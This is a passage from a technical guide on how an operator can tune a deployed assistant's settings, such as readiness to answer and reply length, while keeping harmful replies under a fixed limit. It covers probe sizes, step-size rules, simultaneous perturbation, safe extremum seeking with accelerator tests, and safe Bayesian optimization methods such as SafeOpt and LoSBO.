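The formula does not include harm, so the operator has to check the probe size it gives against the safety limit. With a slope bound of 4, probes of up to 0.125 stay within the limit. The margin for measurement error lowers this maximum to 0.1125, so the operator may use 0.1.

If the slope bound is 10 instead of 4, the largest safe probe shrinks to 0.5/10 = 0.05, half of the best size, because the harmful rate can rise by only 0.5 points before it reaches the limit. The standard error doubles to 0.057, and the operator needs 40,000 scores on each side instead of 10,000 to bring it back to 0.028. The bias falls to 0.005, which offsets this only slightly. Assuming a slope bound of 4 saves three quarters of the traffic, so an operator in a hurry has a reason to believe the lower figure. It is safer to settle the bound before working out how much traffic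 the probe needs, and to start at 0.05 if the evidence for the bound is thin. The first results then show whether the harmful rate is rising faster than the operator assumed.

The lower probe has a drawback too, because at 0.40 the assistant refuses more people with legitimate questions and the average usefulness score falls to about 0.49. If the operator has promised that no group's score will fall more than 5% below the baseline, the score must stay at or above 0.57, and the lower probe can go down by only about 0.027. If both probes were that size, the standard error would be about 0.105.

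The operator could instead compare 0.60 with the baseline and leave out the lower group, so that nobody receives a less useful assistant. Nearly all users are on the baseline, so the operator can score enough of their answers to make the chance error on that side negligible. The standard error of the slope is then 0.4/(0.1 × √10,000) = 0.04. But the term in f″ no longer cancels, so the bias grows in proportion to a rather than a². On the S-shaped curve, the one-sided comparison gives a slope of 1.03 against the true 1.10, which is close enough for choosing a direction.

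### How far to move the baseline

Once the operator has a slope, the next decision is the update step, which affects every user. Write s for the step and L for the largest size of the second derivative of f, which measures how sharply the curve bends. Then

f(x + s) ≥ f(x) + f′(x)s − Ls²/2.

The first term after f(x) is the improvement predicted from the slope, and the second is the most that curvature can reduce it. The guaranteed improvement is largest at s = f′(x)/L and falls to zero at twice that step. On the S-shaped curve L is about 2, so a slope of 1.1 gives a step of 0.55, which would take the baseline to 1.05, past the end of the scale. Usefulness keeps rising all the way to 1, so the safety limit is the operator's only reason to stop earlier.

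Many settings do have a best value in the middle. Suppose the assistant has a second setting for the length of its replies, also from 0 to 1, with a baseline of 0.60. Usefulness is highest at 0.70, and the curvature is again 2, so the slope at the baseline is 0.2. A common rule is to move in proportion to the estimated slope:

new baseline = old baseline + gain × estimated slope.

With no noise, a gain of 0.5 would move the length setting to the peak in one step. A gain above 1 makes the rule unstable, because each update overshoots the peak and lands farther from it than before. With noise, even 0.5 is too high. At the peak, where the true slope is zero, a standard error of 0.028 in the slope estimate would still shift the baseline by about 0.014 at every update. A gain of 0.1 cuts these shifts to about 0.003, and over many updates the baseline typically stays within about 0.005 of the peak.

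To remove the remaining wandering, the operator can shrink the gain over time. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro worked out the conditions for this in 1951 for the related problem of finding the setting at which a noisy measurement has a desired average. The gains must have an infinite sum, so that the baseline can reach the answer from any starting point, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise eventually averages out. Gains of 0.1, 0.1/2, 0.1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions. Halving the gain each time violates the first, because the gains add up to only 0.2 and the baseline can stall before it reaches the peak.

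In 1952, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz extended the method to find a peak using pairs of probes. They shrank the probe size as well as the gain, because a fixed probe size leaves a bias that doesn't shrink. Smaller probes give noisier slope estimates, so the gain has to shrink fast enough to compensate. For example, the probe size at update k could be 0.1/k^(1/6) and the gain 0.1/k.

These results assume that the peak stays where it is. Users' requests change, as Seegmiller and Preum found, and a gain that has shrunk for a long time can no longer keep up. After 100 updates, a gain of 0.1/k has fallen to 0.001. If the best reply length then moves, each update closes only 0.2% of the gap, compared with 20% for a constant gain of 0.1. Even with the constant gain, the baseline settles about 0.01 behind the best length if that length shifts by 0.002 between updates. A higher gain would reduce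 the lag but increase the wandering, so an operator who expects drift has to accept some of both.

Drift also affects how much evidence the operator should collect before each move. In Rutten's simulations, it was better to act on weaker evidence when the process was changing or produced few measurements than when it was stable or easy to sample. The exact amount of evidence mattered little when there were many factors. Rutten was measuring how fast a process improved, so an operator with a safety limit should not relax the checks on harmful replies because of drift or scarce measurements.

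Each move should have a hard cap, whatever the gain. If a fault makes the grader score every answer in the lower probe group as 0, the estimated slope becomes about 0.70/0.2 = 3.5, and a gain of 0.1 turns this into an update step of 0.35. That would move every user to 0.85, where the ceiling on the harmful rate is 1.9%. With a cap of 0.02, they would move only to 0.52, where the ceiling is 0.58%, and the operator would have time to find the fault before the next move.

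Each upward move also reduces the room for later probes. After one step of 0.02, the upper probe at 0.62 is still inside the safe edge of 0.625. After a second step, the probe size must drop to 0.085, and at a baseline of 0.60 it would be 0.025. The operator can regain some room by measuring the harmful rate at the new baseline, which may be lower than the ceiling, and recalculating the edge from there. Methods that search outward from settings known to be safe do this systematically. A cap on total distance from the original baseline, in addition to the cap on each step, ensures that somebody reviews the evidence before many small moves add up to a large one.

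### Many settings at once

Box's pattern becomes unwieldy with more than a few settings, since it has four corners for two settings but 1,024 for ten. In *Evolutionary Operations*, Bender, Douglass and Kramer recommend keeping to one or two variables. An operator could instead probe one setting at a time, with a higher and a lower value for each, but ten settings would still need 20 groups of users.

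In 1992 James Spall, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, published *simultaneous perturbation*, a method that needs only two groups however many settings there are. For each setting, the operator flips a coin to choose a sign, +1 or −1. One group receives the baseline with every setting moved by the probe size in the direction of its sign, and the other receives the baseline with every setting moved the same amount in the opposite direction. The operator subtracts the second group's average score from the first's and divides by twice the probe size. Multiplying the result by each setting's sign gives a slope estimate for that setting.

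The difference between the groups mixes the effects of all the settings, but the resulting errors cancel over many updates because the signs of the changes are random. Suppose the slope is 1.1 for readiness to answer and 0.2 for reply length. If both signs are positive, the effects add up to 1.3, and the method assigns a slope of 1.3 to both settings. If readiness is positive and length is negative, the combined effect is 0.9, so the estimates are 0.9 for readiness and −0.9 for length. Each pair of estimates is wrong, and the second has the wrong sign for length, but the two pairs average to the true slopes of 1.1 and 0.2.

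Spall showed that, under suitable conditions, the method reaches a given accuracy in about as many updates as probing one setting at a time. With ten settings, it therefore needs about a tenth of the measurements. For practical use, he advised reducing the probe size very slowly, in proportion to 1/k^0.101 at update k, so that it halves over about the first thousand updates.

Safety limits can eliminate this saving. Suppose all ten settings might affect the harmful rate, each with a slope bound of 4. Moving them all by a could add up to 40a percentage points, so a can be at most 0.0125. Probing one setting at a time allows a change of 0.1, eight times as large. To get the same standard error from probes an eighth of the size, the operator needs 64 times as many scores in each group. The two groups then need 1,280,000 scores, compared with 200,000 for probing one setting at a time with 20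 groups of 10,000. The random mixing of effects adds further error.

If most settings have little influence on harmful replies, the operator can give each setting its own probe size, with small probes for those that matter to safety and larger ones for the rest. This requires a separate slope bound for each setting and evidence to support each bound.

Settings can also interact, so that moving two together does more harm than the sum of moving each alone. For example, raising either readiness or length by 0.1 lifts the harmful rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, so an operator who added the effects would expect 0.7% from raising both. But a readier assistant that writes longer answers might give complete instructions where it used to give hints, and the true rate might be 1.15%, above the limit. Suppose that lowering both settings also raises the rate, to 0.75%, because short refusals leave people misinformed.

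This interaction would not affect the slope estimates. The two groups differ by 1.15 − 0.75 = 0.40 points. Without the interaction, their rates would have been 0.7% and 0.3%, which also differ by 0.40 points. An interaction between two settings adds the same amount to the rates at opposite corners, so it cancels when the operator subtracts one rate from the other.

The interaction does show up in the average of the two groups, which is 0.95%. Without an interaction, the average would equal the baseline rate of 0.5%. Box's pattern includes this kind of comparison, because the workers also run the process at the centre and compare it with the corners. An operator using simultaneous perturbation should therefore keep a randomly chosen baseline group running alongside the two probe groups, and compare each group's harmful rate with the limit before calculating any slope.

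A live comparison reveals a bad interaction between settings only after some users have received that combination. Replaying stored conversations at a proposed pair of corners can find the worst interactions before then. With random signs, the operator has to repeat the replay at nearly every update, because ten settings have 512 pairs of opposite corners and a new draw will usually pick an untested pair. An operator who cannot run that much replay can draw only from a short list of corners already tested offline, or move only settings that are unlikely to affect one another.

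## Adjusting a setting continuously with small oscillations

In the methods described so far, the operator collects a batch of results, calculates a slope and then moves the baseline. *Extremum seeking* does all three continuously. A controller moves the setting slightly up and down around the baseline, measures how the score changes in response, and keeps shifting the baseline towards better scores. The method dates from 1922, but the first rigorous proof that a classic version is stable appeared in 2000, according to *Extremum seeking from 1922 to 2010*.

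### How an oscillation reveals a slope

Take the reply-length setting again, with its baseline at 0.60 and its best value at 0.70. Suppose the usefulness score is f(x) = 0.61 − (x − 0.70)², so the slope at the baseline is 0.2. The controller repeats four steps:

1. Serve the setting 0.60 + a sin(ωt), where a is the probe size, t is time and ω sets the speed of the oscillation.
2. Multiply each measured score by (2/a) sin(ωt).
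3. Average these products over whole cycles.
4. Move the baseline in proportion to the average.

The table follows one cycle with a probe size of 0.05.

| Point in the cycle | Setting | Score | Multiplier | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.6000 | 0 | 0 |
| One quarter | 0.65 | 0.6075 | 40 | 24.3 |
| Half | 0.60 | 0.6000 | 0 | 0 |
| Three quarters | 0.55 | 0.5875 | −40 | −23.5 |

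The four products average 0.8/4 = 0.2, which is the true slope. To see why, write s for sin(ωt). The score is then 0.60 + 0.2as − a²s², and multiplying it by 2s/a gives

1.2s/a + 0.4s² − 2as³.

Over a full cycle, the positive and negative values of s and s³ cancel, so both average zero. The average of s² is ½, which leaves 0.2. The score's level and curvature drop out. If the curve is not exactly quadratic, a small bias remains that grows with a², as it does when the operator compares two groups.

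To tune several settings together, the controller oscillates each one at its own frequency. The product of two sine waves with different frequencies averages to zero over a long enough time. Multiplying the score by one setting's wave and averaging the result therefore recovers the slope for that setting alone.

### Why the adjustment has to be the slowest part

The calculation assumes that the score responds to the setting immediately. If the response lags by an angle φ, where a full cycle is 360°, the average becomes the slope times cos φ. Suppose scores arrive a day late and each cycle lasts three days. The lag is then 120°, its cosine is −0.5, and the controller estimates a true slope of 0.2 as −0.1, so it moves the baseline the wrong way. With a 20-day cycle, the lag is only 18° and the estimate is 0.19. The operator can correct for a known delay by delaying the multiplier too, but a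 slow oscillation also reduces the error from delays that are unknown or vary.

The baseline has to move slowly relative to the oscillation. If it shifts a long way within one cycle, the controller cannot separate the oscillation's effect on the score from the effect of its own adjustment. Williams, Krstic and Scheinker (2023) prove in *Semi-Global Practical Extremum Seeking with Practical Safety* that, under their assumptions, a small enough gain, which sets how fast the baseline moves, always solves this. Their theorem does not give the gain's value, so in practice engineers find it by trial. In *Experimental Safe Extremum Seeking for Accelerators*, Williams, Scheinker and colleagues (2023) kept the baseline still for the first one to three cycles so that the estimates could settle, then gradually raised the gain from zero until the system performed well enough.

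### A filter for moves that approach the limit too fast

Ordinary extremum seeking pursues the objective and ignores any safety limit. In *safe extremum seeking*, the controller also measures the rate of harm and uses the same oscillation to estimate its slope. Multiplying the rate by the oscillation and averaging gives the slope, and a plain average gives the level. The controller therefore doesn't need a bound on the slope in advance. However, its estimates cover only the range the oscillation has reached, so it cannot detect a sudden jump in harm just beyond that range.

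The variable r is the room left below the limit. In the running example, r = 1.0 − h(x), where h(x) is the percentage of harmful replies. Control engineers call a quantity like r, which is positive while the system is safe and zero at the limit, a *control barrier function*. The controller lets r shrink by at most a chosen fraction c of its current value per unit of time.

Suppose the slope of the objective recommends moving the baseline at speed v₀. The controller solves a small optimization problem, choosing the speed v that

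minimizes (v − v₀)² subject to r′(x)v ≥ −c r(x),

where r′ is the slope of the room. If v₀ satisfies the condition, the controller uses it unchanged. Otherwise it uses the nearest speed that does. With several settings, it adds the smallest correction that satisfies the condition, so the baseline can still slide along the limit towards better settings.

Suppose the operator sets c at 0.1 per day and the gain for readiness to answer at 0.005 per day. At a setting of 0.50, the usefulness slope is 1.1, so the recommended move is 0.0055 a day upward. The room is 0.5 points, so it may shrink by 0.05 points a day. If the harmful rate does rise by 4 points per unit, the baseline may move up by 0.0125 a day, and the filter changes nothing. At about 0.575, only 0.2 points of room remain and the allowed speed has fallen to 0.005 a day, about the recommended speed. Above that setting, the filter slows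 the baseline. The room halves about every seven days, and the baseline approaches 0.625 without reaching it.

The same condition brings the system back if it starts beyond the limit. If the harmful rate started at 1.5%, the 0.5-point excess would halve at least once every seven days. That is far too slow for an assistant that sends a million replies a day, so the operator should roll back instead. A higher c speeds up the return but also lets the baseline approach the limit faster.

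The operator cannot always choose this rate exactly. In the 2023 design, the actual rate of approach depends on the gain, which must be small enough for the method to work from distant starting points. *Local Practical Safe Extremum Seeking with Assignable Rate of Attractivity* (Williams, Krstic and Scheinker, 2024) lets the operator set the rate directly, but its proof covers only starting points near the best safe setting. *Generalized Multi-Constraint Extremum Seeking* (2025) extends the approach to several unknown limits at once.

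### What "practical safety" promises

These designs guarantee *practical safety*. The operator can make violations as small as desired by tuning the controller, but cannot in general reduce them to zero. If r(t) is the room at time t, the guarantee is

r(t) ≥ r(0)e^(−ct) − ε.

The first term on the right is the margin the filter is designed to preserve. The second, ε, is an error that shrinks as the oscillation becomes smaller and faster. The 2024 proof assumes the system responds instantly. Real systems lag, which limits how fast the oscillation can be, so their operators would have to slow the adjustment instead of speeding up the oscillation.

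In the running example, the baseline is 0.625 and the probe size is 0.05, so the harmful rate violates the limit at the top of every swing, where it reaches 1.2%. Cutting the probe size to 0.01 lowers that peak to 1.04%, but the controller then needs 25 times as many conversations to estimate the slopes equally well. Keeping the probe size at 0.05 and giving the filter a stricter limit of 0.8% takes fewer conversations. The baseline then stops at 0.575, and the swings peak at 0.625.

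Williams, Scheinker and colleagues recommend this kind of margin. For example, if a signal must never fall below 0.5, the designer can set the filter's limit at 0.6, as long as the oscillation and estimation errors don't use up the extra 0.1. They add that preventing a catastrophe requires a separate, higher-level system that shuts everything down when the violation is large enough. Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026) also rely on a margin in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*. They prove that, for control systems with fast and slow parts, a safety guarantee calculated as if the fast part had already settled can extend to the whole system, provided that the guarantee includes some spare room and the fast part is fast enough.

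The proofs for extremum seeking also assume exact measurements, so the assistant's operator would need to add the usual margin for chance error.

### A penalty in place of the filter

Wang, McNamee and Nili Ahmadabadi (2026), in *Logarithmic Barrier Functions for Practically Safe Extremum Seeking Control*, object that a filter can switch on and off repeatedly near the limit and make the setting jitter, which engineers call *chattering*. Their controller has no filter. It adds a penalty to the objective that grows without bound as the room approaches zero. In the running example, it would maximize

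f(x) + μ log r(x),

where f is usefulness and μ is the weight of the penalty. With μ = 0.05, the baseline would settle at about 0.575, where the pull of the objective and the push of the penalty balance. With μ = 0.01 it would settle at about 0.614. The penalty therefore always holds the baseline back from the limit, even when the best permitted setting lies exactly there.

If the oscillation is small and fast enough, the system provably never crosses the limit. This is a stronger guarantee than keeping violations small. The proof assumes a quadratic objective, a response that does not change over time, and exact measurements. Noise is a particular problem because the method takes the logarithm of the measured distance below the limit. A single noisy reading above the limit makes that distance negative, so the logarithm is undefined.

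The comparison with the filter, all in simulation, is less favourable to the penalty than it looks. In the simplest case the setting must stay below −1 and the objective is best at 0, so the best permitted setting is −1. Both controllers swing the setting by 0.25. The filter settled at the limit, so its swings crossed it. The penalty never crossed the limit, but with the weight of 3 used in the simulation, its balance point works out at −1.82. A filter with a margin of 0.25 would also have avoided crossing, and would have settled near −1.25, closer to the best permitted setting. The 2024 filter also switches on and off smoothly rather than sharply, which weakens the objection about chattering.

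### Tests on particle accelerators

Most of the experimental evidence comes from the accelerator at the Los Alamos Neutron Science Center. Its beam carries up to 800 kilowatts and can burn through the pipe that contains it. Its components drift, so the machine needs weeks of tuning every year and hundreds of hours more while it is running. Williams, Scheinker and colleagues tested safe extremum seeking there in two simulations and one live run.

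The first simulation adjusted four magnets to produce a beam spot 2.5 centimetres across while keeping at least 80% of the beam. From 100 random starting points, ordinary extremum seeking generally came closer to the target size than the safe version, but its beam losses varied. In the run examined in detail, it fell below the 80% limit and the safe version did not. The researchers made up the formula for beam loss, so this simulation provides little evidence about losses in the real machine.

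In the second, they adjusted six magnets to make the beam as narrow as possible, again while keeping at least 80% of it. Ordinary extremum seeking, without a safety constraint, lost about 30% of the beam. They also tried the common approach of combining beam size and beam loss in one score. A weight of about 0.07 on the loss would have matched the safe method, but nobody could have known that weight beforehand. The safe method stayed approximately within the limit at every value of c they tried. These results support measuring safety separately from the objective.

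In the live run, the controller adjusted three steering magnets to maximize the current reaching a point downstream, while limiting the current striking a collimator, a part that intercepts the edges of the beam, to about 0.5 milliamps. The researchers first tuned the magnets by hand, then deliberately detuned them and started the controller. It recovered the original condition, with 1.8 milliamps downstream and a collimator current close to the limit. The run shows that the controller can bring a machine back to a limit it has broken, but not that it can start within the limit and never cross it. It was also a single demonstration, and the researchers already knew a good setting for the magnets. The abstract of a later talk, Williams and Scheinker (2025), *Safe extremum seeking for real-time adaptive accelerator control*, describes the method as "guaranteeing" safe operating conditions,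 which is a stronger claim than their theorems support.

Other accelerator experiments used ordinary extremum seeking and protected the machine in different ways. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, one controller slowly adjusted five magnet settings to shrink an electron beam. This also pushed the beam off its path, so a second controller adjusted nine steering magnets to hold it in place. The final beam was about half the size the team had achieved before, according to *Advanced Control Methods for Particle Accelerators (ACM4PA) 2019 Workshop Report* (2020).

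*Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE* (Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues, 2026) describes tuning a linear accelerator at Los Alamos in two stages. The team first searched with a statistical model built from simulations and past data, limiting how far any setting could move at each step. They then switched to extremum seeking to follow the machine's drift. In live tests, this cut beam losses, measured at the end of the accelerator, by about 25%. The team limited step size but set no explicit limit on beam loss.

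### What an AI system must offer

Operators can measure an accelerator's beam current repeatedly, and almost as soon as the magnets change. The method suits an AI system if its feedback is similarly fast, frequent and numeric, and if the setting can move by small amounts. It does not suit rewording an instruction or swapping a model, because those changes cannot be made by small amounts. It is also unsuitable when a harm appears only after a user has acted on advice about a drug dose, because that feedback is too slow.

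The assistant's readiness setting meets these conditions only in part. An automatic grader can score replies within seconds, but harmful replies are rare. An oscillation needs twice as many conversations as two groups held at fixed settings to estimate a slope equally well, because the setting spends much of each cycle near the middle, where scores provide little information about the slope. With a probe size of 0.05, estimating the slope of the harmful rate with a standard error of 1 point per unit takes about 40,000 conversations. The 2% test group would need ten days for each estimate, and the baseline should barely move in that time. Using all the traffic would shorten this to about five hours, but the oscillation would then affect every user.

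If each oscillation lasts 24 hours and people ask riskier questions at night, the controller will attribute the difference to the setting. The operator could avoid this by moving the setting in opposite directions for two groups of users and subtracting one group's results from the other's. But an operator who can serve two settings at once could instead hold each group at a different fixed setting and need half the data.

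Extremum seeking is more useful when a setting has to be the same for everyone. For example, a server that runs a language model may wait a few milliseconds to collect several requests and process them together. A longer wait lets the hardware handle more requests but delays each user, and the best wait changes with the load. The server can measure throughput and delay thousands of times a minute, so a controller could oscillate the wait by a millisecond and filter any move that would bring the delay too close to its limit.

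## Searching outward from settings known to be safe

An extremum-seeking controller collects evidence only about the range its oscillation covers. An operator who can hold a group of users at a fixed setting learns more from each measurement, because the slope bound limits how high the reading could be at nearby settings. When a probe at the edge of the safe set gives a good reading, the safe set expands and the next probe can go further. Methods that search this way belong to *safe Bayesian optimization*.

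The best-known method of this kind is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) lists uses of SafeOpt and its variants in controller tuning, robot learning and deep brain stimulation, and tests whether SafeOpt's safety guarantee holds in practice.

### How SafeOpt chooses the next probe

SafeOpt starts from at least one setting that the operator knows to be safe, here the baseline of 0.50. It fits a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves, to the readings. Each new reading makes curves that pass far from it less likely. For every setting x, the model gives a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the readings and grows with distance from them. The *kernel*, a formula for how closely the values at two settings should agree, controls how fast σ(x) grows.

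Suppose the operator models the harmful rate as varying by about 0.5 percentage points around 0.5%, with a kernel of 0.25 × exp(−d²/0.08) for settings a distance d apart. At the baseline setting of 0.50, the measured rate is 0.50%, with a standard error of 0.025 points. The model's standard deviation is 0.025 points at 0.50, 0.13 at 0.55 and 0.24 at 0.60. If the next probe, at 0.60, measures a rate of 0.70%, the estimate for 0.65 becomes 0.77%, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points. This estimate is above 0.70% because the model extrapolates the rise between 0.50 and 0.60.

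SafeOpt then draws a lower and an upper bound around the estimate:

ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x).

The multiplier β has to be large enough that the true curve stays between the bounds at every setting for the whole search, with a probability the operator chooses, such as 99%. In each round, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. It enlarges the safe set. A new setting x′ joins if u(x) + L|x′ − x| ≤ 1.0 for some x already in the set, where u is the upper bound on the harmful rate and L is the slope bound.
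2. It lists the safe settings that might be the best. If usefulness at 0.61 is at least 0.70, a setting whose upper bound is 0.65 drops off this list.
3. It lists the safe settings that might enlarge the set. These are the settings where a harmful rate as low as ℓ(x) would bring in a setting that is still outside.
4. It probes whichever setting on either list has the widest gap between its bounds, then refits the model.

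The original SafeOpt maximized a single measure while keeping it above a minimum value. Later versions model each safety measure separately, which the assistant needs.

The last step tends to send probes to the edge of the safe set, where the model is least certain. In the example, it would favour 0.61 over 0.55. SafeOpt does not count the harm a probe causes, so it treats safe settings with harmful rates of 0.95% and 0.55% as equally acceptable. The operator has to track the harm budget separately.

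### How far the safe set grows

The table shows three readings, each with a measurement error of at most 0.05 points. The operator adds 0.05 points to each reading, subtracts the total from the 1.0% limit, and divides the remainder by the slope bound of 4.

| Setting | Reading | Highest true rate | Room left | Distance allowed | New edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50% | 0.55% | 0.45 | 0.1125 | about 0.61 |
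| 0.61 | 0.70% | 0.75% | 0.25 | 0.0625 | about 0.67 |
| 0.67 | 0.80% | 0.85% | 0.15 | 0.0375 | about 0.71 |

On the S-shaped usefulness curve used earlier, moving from 0.50 to 0.71 raises the average score from 0.60 to about 0.80. A calculation from the baseline alone would never have allowed 0.71. SafeOpt can go slightly beyond the settings in the table, because it also expands the safe set from untried settings where the model's uncertainty is low.

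The steps get shorter as the measured harmful rate nears its limit, and the search stalls when that rate reaches 0.95%. If the rate keeps climbing as it did between these readings, the search will stall at a setting of about 0.76. A slope bound that is too high slows the search but doesn't change where it stalls. A bound of 8, for example, would halve the distance each reading allows.

With a margin of 0.05 points, the probe at 0.61 needs about 111,000 conversations and the one at 0.67 about 127,000. At 2% of traffic, the two probes would take 60 days and add about 3,000 harmful replies, three times the budget. Exposing more users would shorten the test but not reduce the harm, because the test would need the same number of conversations. A wider margin would reduce the harm. With a margin of 0.1 for the probes, the operator could probe 0.61 and then 0.66, adding about 700 harmful replies,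 and the edge would still reach about 0.69.

### When the slope bound is wrong

Suppose the operator assumes a slope bound of 2 points per unit when the harmful rate actually rises by 4. The first reading leaves 0.45 points of room, so the calculation allows a move of 0.225, to 0.725. The true rate there is 0.5 + 4 × 0.225 = 1.4%. Of the test group's 20,000 daily replies, 280 would be harmful, compared with 100 at the baseline. The operator would discover the mistake from the reading at 0.725, but only after users had received those replies.

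A cautious first probe at 0.55 would reveal more safely that the slope bound of 2 is too low. The true rate there is 0.7%, which is within the limit but above the 0.6% maximum that the bound implies. Even if a reading of 0.7% is 0.05 percentage points too high, the slope must be at least (0.65 − 0.50)/0.05 = 3.

This check covers only the range from 0.50 to 0.55, and a curve can steepen sharply further out. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its distance from a target by a fixed number at every step. The distance slowly shrinks to zero if that number is 0.9999 but grows without limit if it is 1.0001. Measurements well inside the stable range would not reveal that change.

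### A smoothness bound nobody can work out

SafeOpt's guarantee also depends on β, and the valid formula for β has the form

β = B + a term for noise, the readings so far and the required confidence.

B is an upper bound on the curve's *norm* in a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS), the collection of curves that the kernel can build. The norm combines how far a curve swings with how abruptly it does so. If f is a sum of kernel bumps centred at settings xᵢ with weights aᵢ, then

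norm² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

With a kernel scaled to a peak of 1, a single bump of height 1 has a norm of 1, while a curve that rises to 1 and then dips to −1 over two length scales has a norm of about 1.6.

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical expressions for this norm and found none that turns practical knowledge into a numerical upper bound. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) raised the same objection for control engineers in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*. The assistant's operator can debate whether the harmful rate could rise by more than 4 points per unit, but has no comparable way to decide whether the norm is 3 or 30.

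In practice, programmers have set β to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4 instead of using the formula. Fiedler's team generated 100 random curves with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 sets of noisy readings from each. With β = 2, the bounds failed to contain the true curve in 27% of the sets on average. The test was demanding because the readings covered only a quarter of the range over which the bounds had to hold.

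They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 curves with a norm of 10. In the table, "final performance" is the share of the distance from the safety threshold to the curve's true peak that the search covered. The last row is LoSBO, their alternative, which uses only the slope bound and a noise bound for safety.

| Method | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst curve | Final performance |
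|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, true norm of 10 | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 20 | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

The guarantee is supposed to hold for every curve the operator might face. In the runs with an assumed norm, the operator's tolerance was 1%, but on one curve more than 13% of runs broke the limit, even though the average was 0.86%. Guessing the norm too high is safe but often prevents exploration. When the assumed norm was twice the true one, two thirds of the runs never started exploring.

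The kernel can be wrong too. When Fiedler's team gave SafeOpt the correct norm but a length scale four times too long, they recorded violations in 12.57% of all runs and 9.43% of runs on the worst curve. At least one of these figures must be wrong, since the worst curve's violation rate cannot be below the average, but both are far above 1%.

Experiments on real robots have succeeded with a constant β, as Fiedler's team acknowledge. A constant is reasonable where a violation means only a failed run and the engineer can adjust β afterwards. But an operator who must never violate the limit cannot tune β by trial and error.

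### Relying on the slope bound alone

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, keeps the Gaussian process for deciding which setting to probe but ignores it when deciding which settings are safe. If y is the reading at x and E is the largest possible measurement error, a setting x′ is safe when

y + E + L|x′ − x| ≤ 1.0.

The true rate at x is at most y + E, and the rate at x′ can exceed it by at most L|x′ − x|. If E and L are correct, no probe breaks the limit, however inaccurate the Gaussian process is, so the operator can change β freely to speed up the search.

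The zero violations in the table follow from this proof, so the experiments are evidence about performance rather than safety. The setup also favored the method, because the team calculated each slope bound from the test curve itself, adding 10%, and generated noise that never exceeded a known maximum. They have no proof that LoSBO finds the best reachable setting, and they suspect it could get stuck on unusual curves, although they never saw this happen.

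Counts of harmful replies have no fixed maximum error. With a margin of two standard errors, there is about a 21% chance that at least one of ten readings is too low by more than the margin. A margin of three standard errors cuts that chance to about 1.3%. A reading that is too low by more than the margin causes a violation only if the harmful rate also rises nearly as steeply as the slope bound allows.

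Readings can also cause false alarms. A probe with a true rate of 0.98% is within the limit, but its reading may be 1.03% and trigger a rollback. Fiedler's team suggest doubling E in the safety calculation to avoid this, which would move the first edge in the running example from 0.61 to 0.60.

The operator still has to estimate the slope bound, which Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) argue in *PACSBO* is itself a difficult problem for an unknown curve. Probing the live system to find the bound is circular, because choosing safe probes already requires it. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) suggests using simulation or a sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly the result responds to each setting.

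For the assistant, the equivalent is replaying stored conversations across the whole range of the setting. If the steepest stretch in replay is 2.7 points per unit, multiplying by OpenAI's median forecast error of 1.5 gives about 4 points per unit. Half of OpenAI's forecasts had larger errors, so a cautious operator would use a larger factor. This argument is still easier to check than one about a norm, because it concerns harmful replies and uses data the operator already has.

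The automotive method also handles several safety measures, each with its own slope bound. Suppose the operator adds a limit of 0.3% on dangerous medical advice. The current rate is 0.1%, with a measurement error of 0.02 points, and the slope bound is 2. This limit allows a move of (0.3 − 0.12)/2 = 0.09, so the first probe can go only to 0.59, although the limit on the overall harmful rate would allow 0.61.

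### Estimating the norm from the readings

Other researchers still use the norm, as SafeOpt does, but try to estimate it during the search. In PACSBO, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann combined a small neural network's estimate with the norms of random curves that fit the readings so far. They proved that the combined estimate exceeds the true norm with high probability if the average norm of the random curves is at least as large as the true one, but they did not prove that the whole search is safe.

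The 2025 method by Tokmak and colleagues adds that proof. At each round, it generates 1,000 random curves that match the readings, allowing for noise, and behave differently elsewhere. It then picks a norm that only a small share of them exceed. With more readings, the random curves vary less and the estimate tightens. In a test on 200 curves with known norms, the method underestimated the norms of two. With the researchers' chosen parameters, the probability that no probe breaks the limit is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and this guarantee holds with 99% confidence. An operator who tolerates only a 5% chance of a violation would need stricter parameters, which would make the search more cautious.

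On a curve with a true norm of 5, the method found the peak without a violation. When SafeOpt assumed a norm of 25, it was too cautious to find the peak, and when it assumed a norm of 1, it made unsafe probes. Results were similar in six simulated robot tasks. On a real pendulum that a motor keeps upright, the method improved two control settings over 30 rounds, and every experiment was safe.

The proof assumes that the norm of the real curve and the norms of the random curves are independent draws from the same distribution. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can sample from the distribution the real curve comes from, so their random curves express a prior belief about what it looks like. If harmful replies jump suddenly at some setting and the generated curves never do, the 89% does not apply. The method replaces a guess about one number with a guess about a family of curves. This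 is an improvement because the estimate responds to data, but the assistant's operator would find the guess about curves harder to defend to a reviewer than a slope bound.

### Safe settings the search cannot reach

Even when its assumptions are correct, SafeOpt is only guaranteed to find the best setting it can reach safely from its starting point. Suppose the harmful rate is above 1.0% between 0.78 and 0.85 but falls to 0.6% at 0.90, because an assistant that answers very readily gives full answers with warnings instead of misleading fragments. The best permitted setting may be 0.90, but a search that starts at 0.50 will never reach it.

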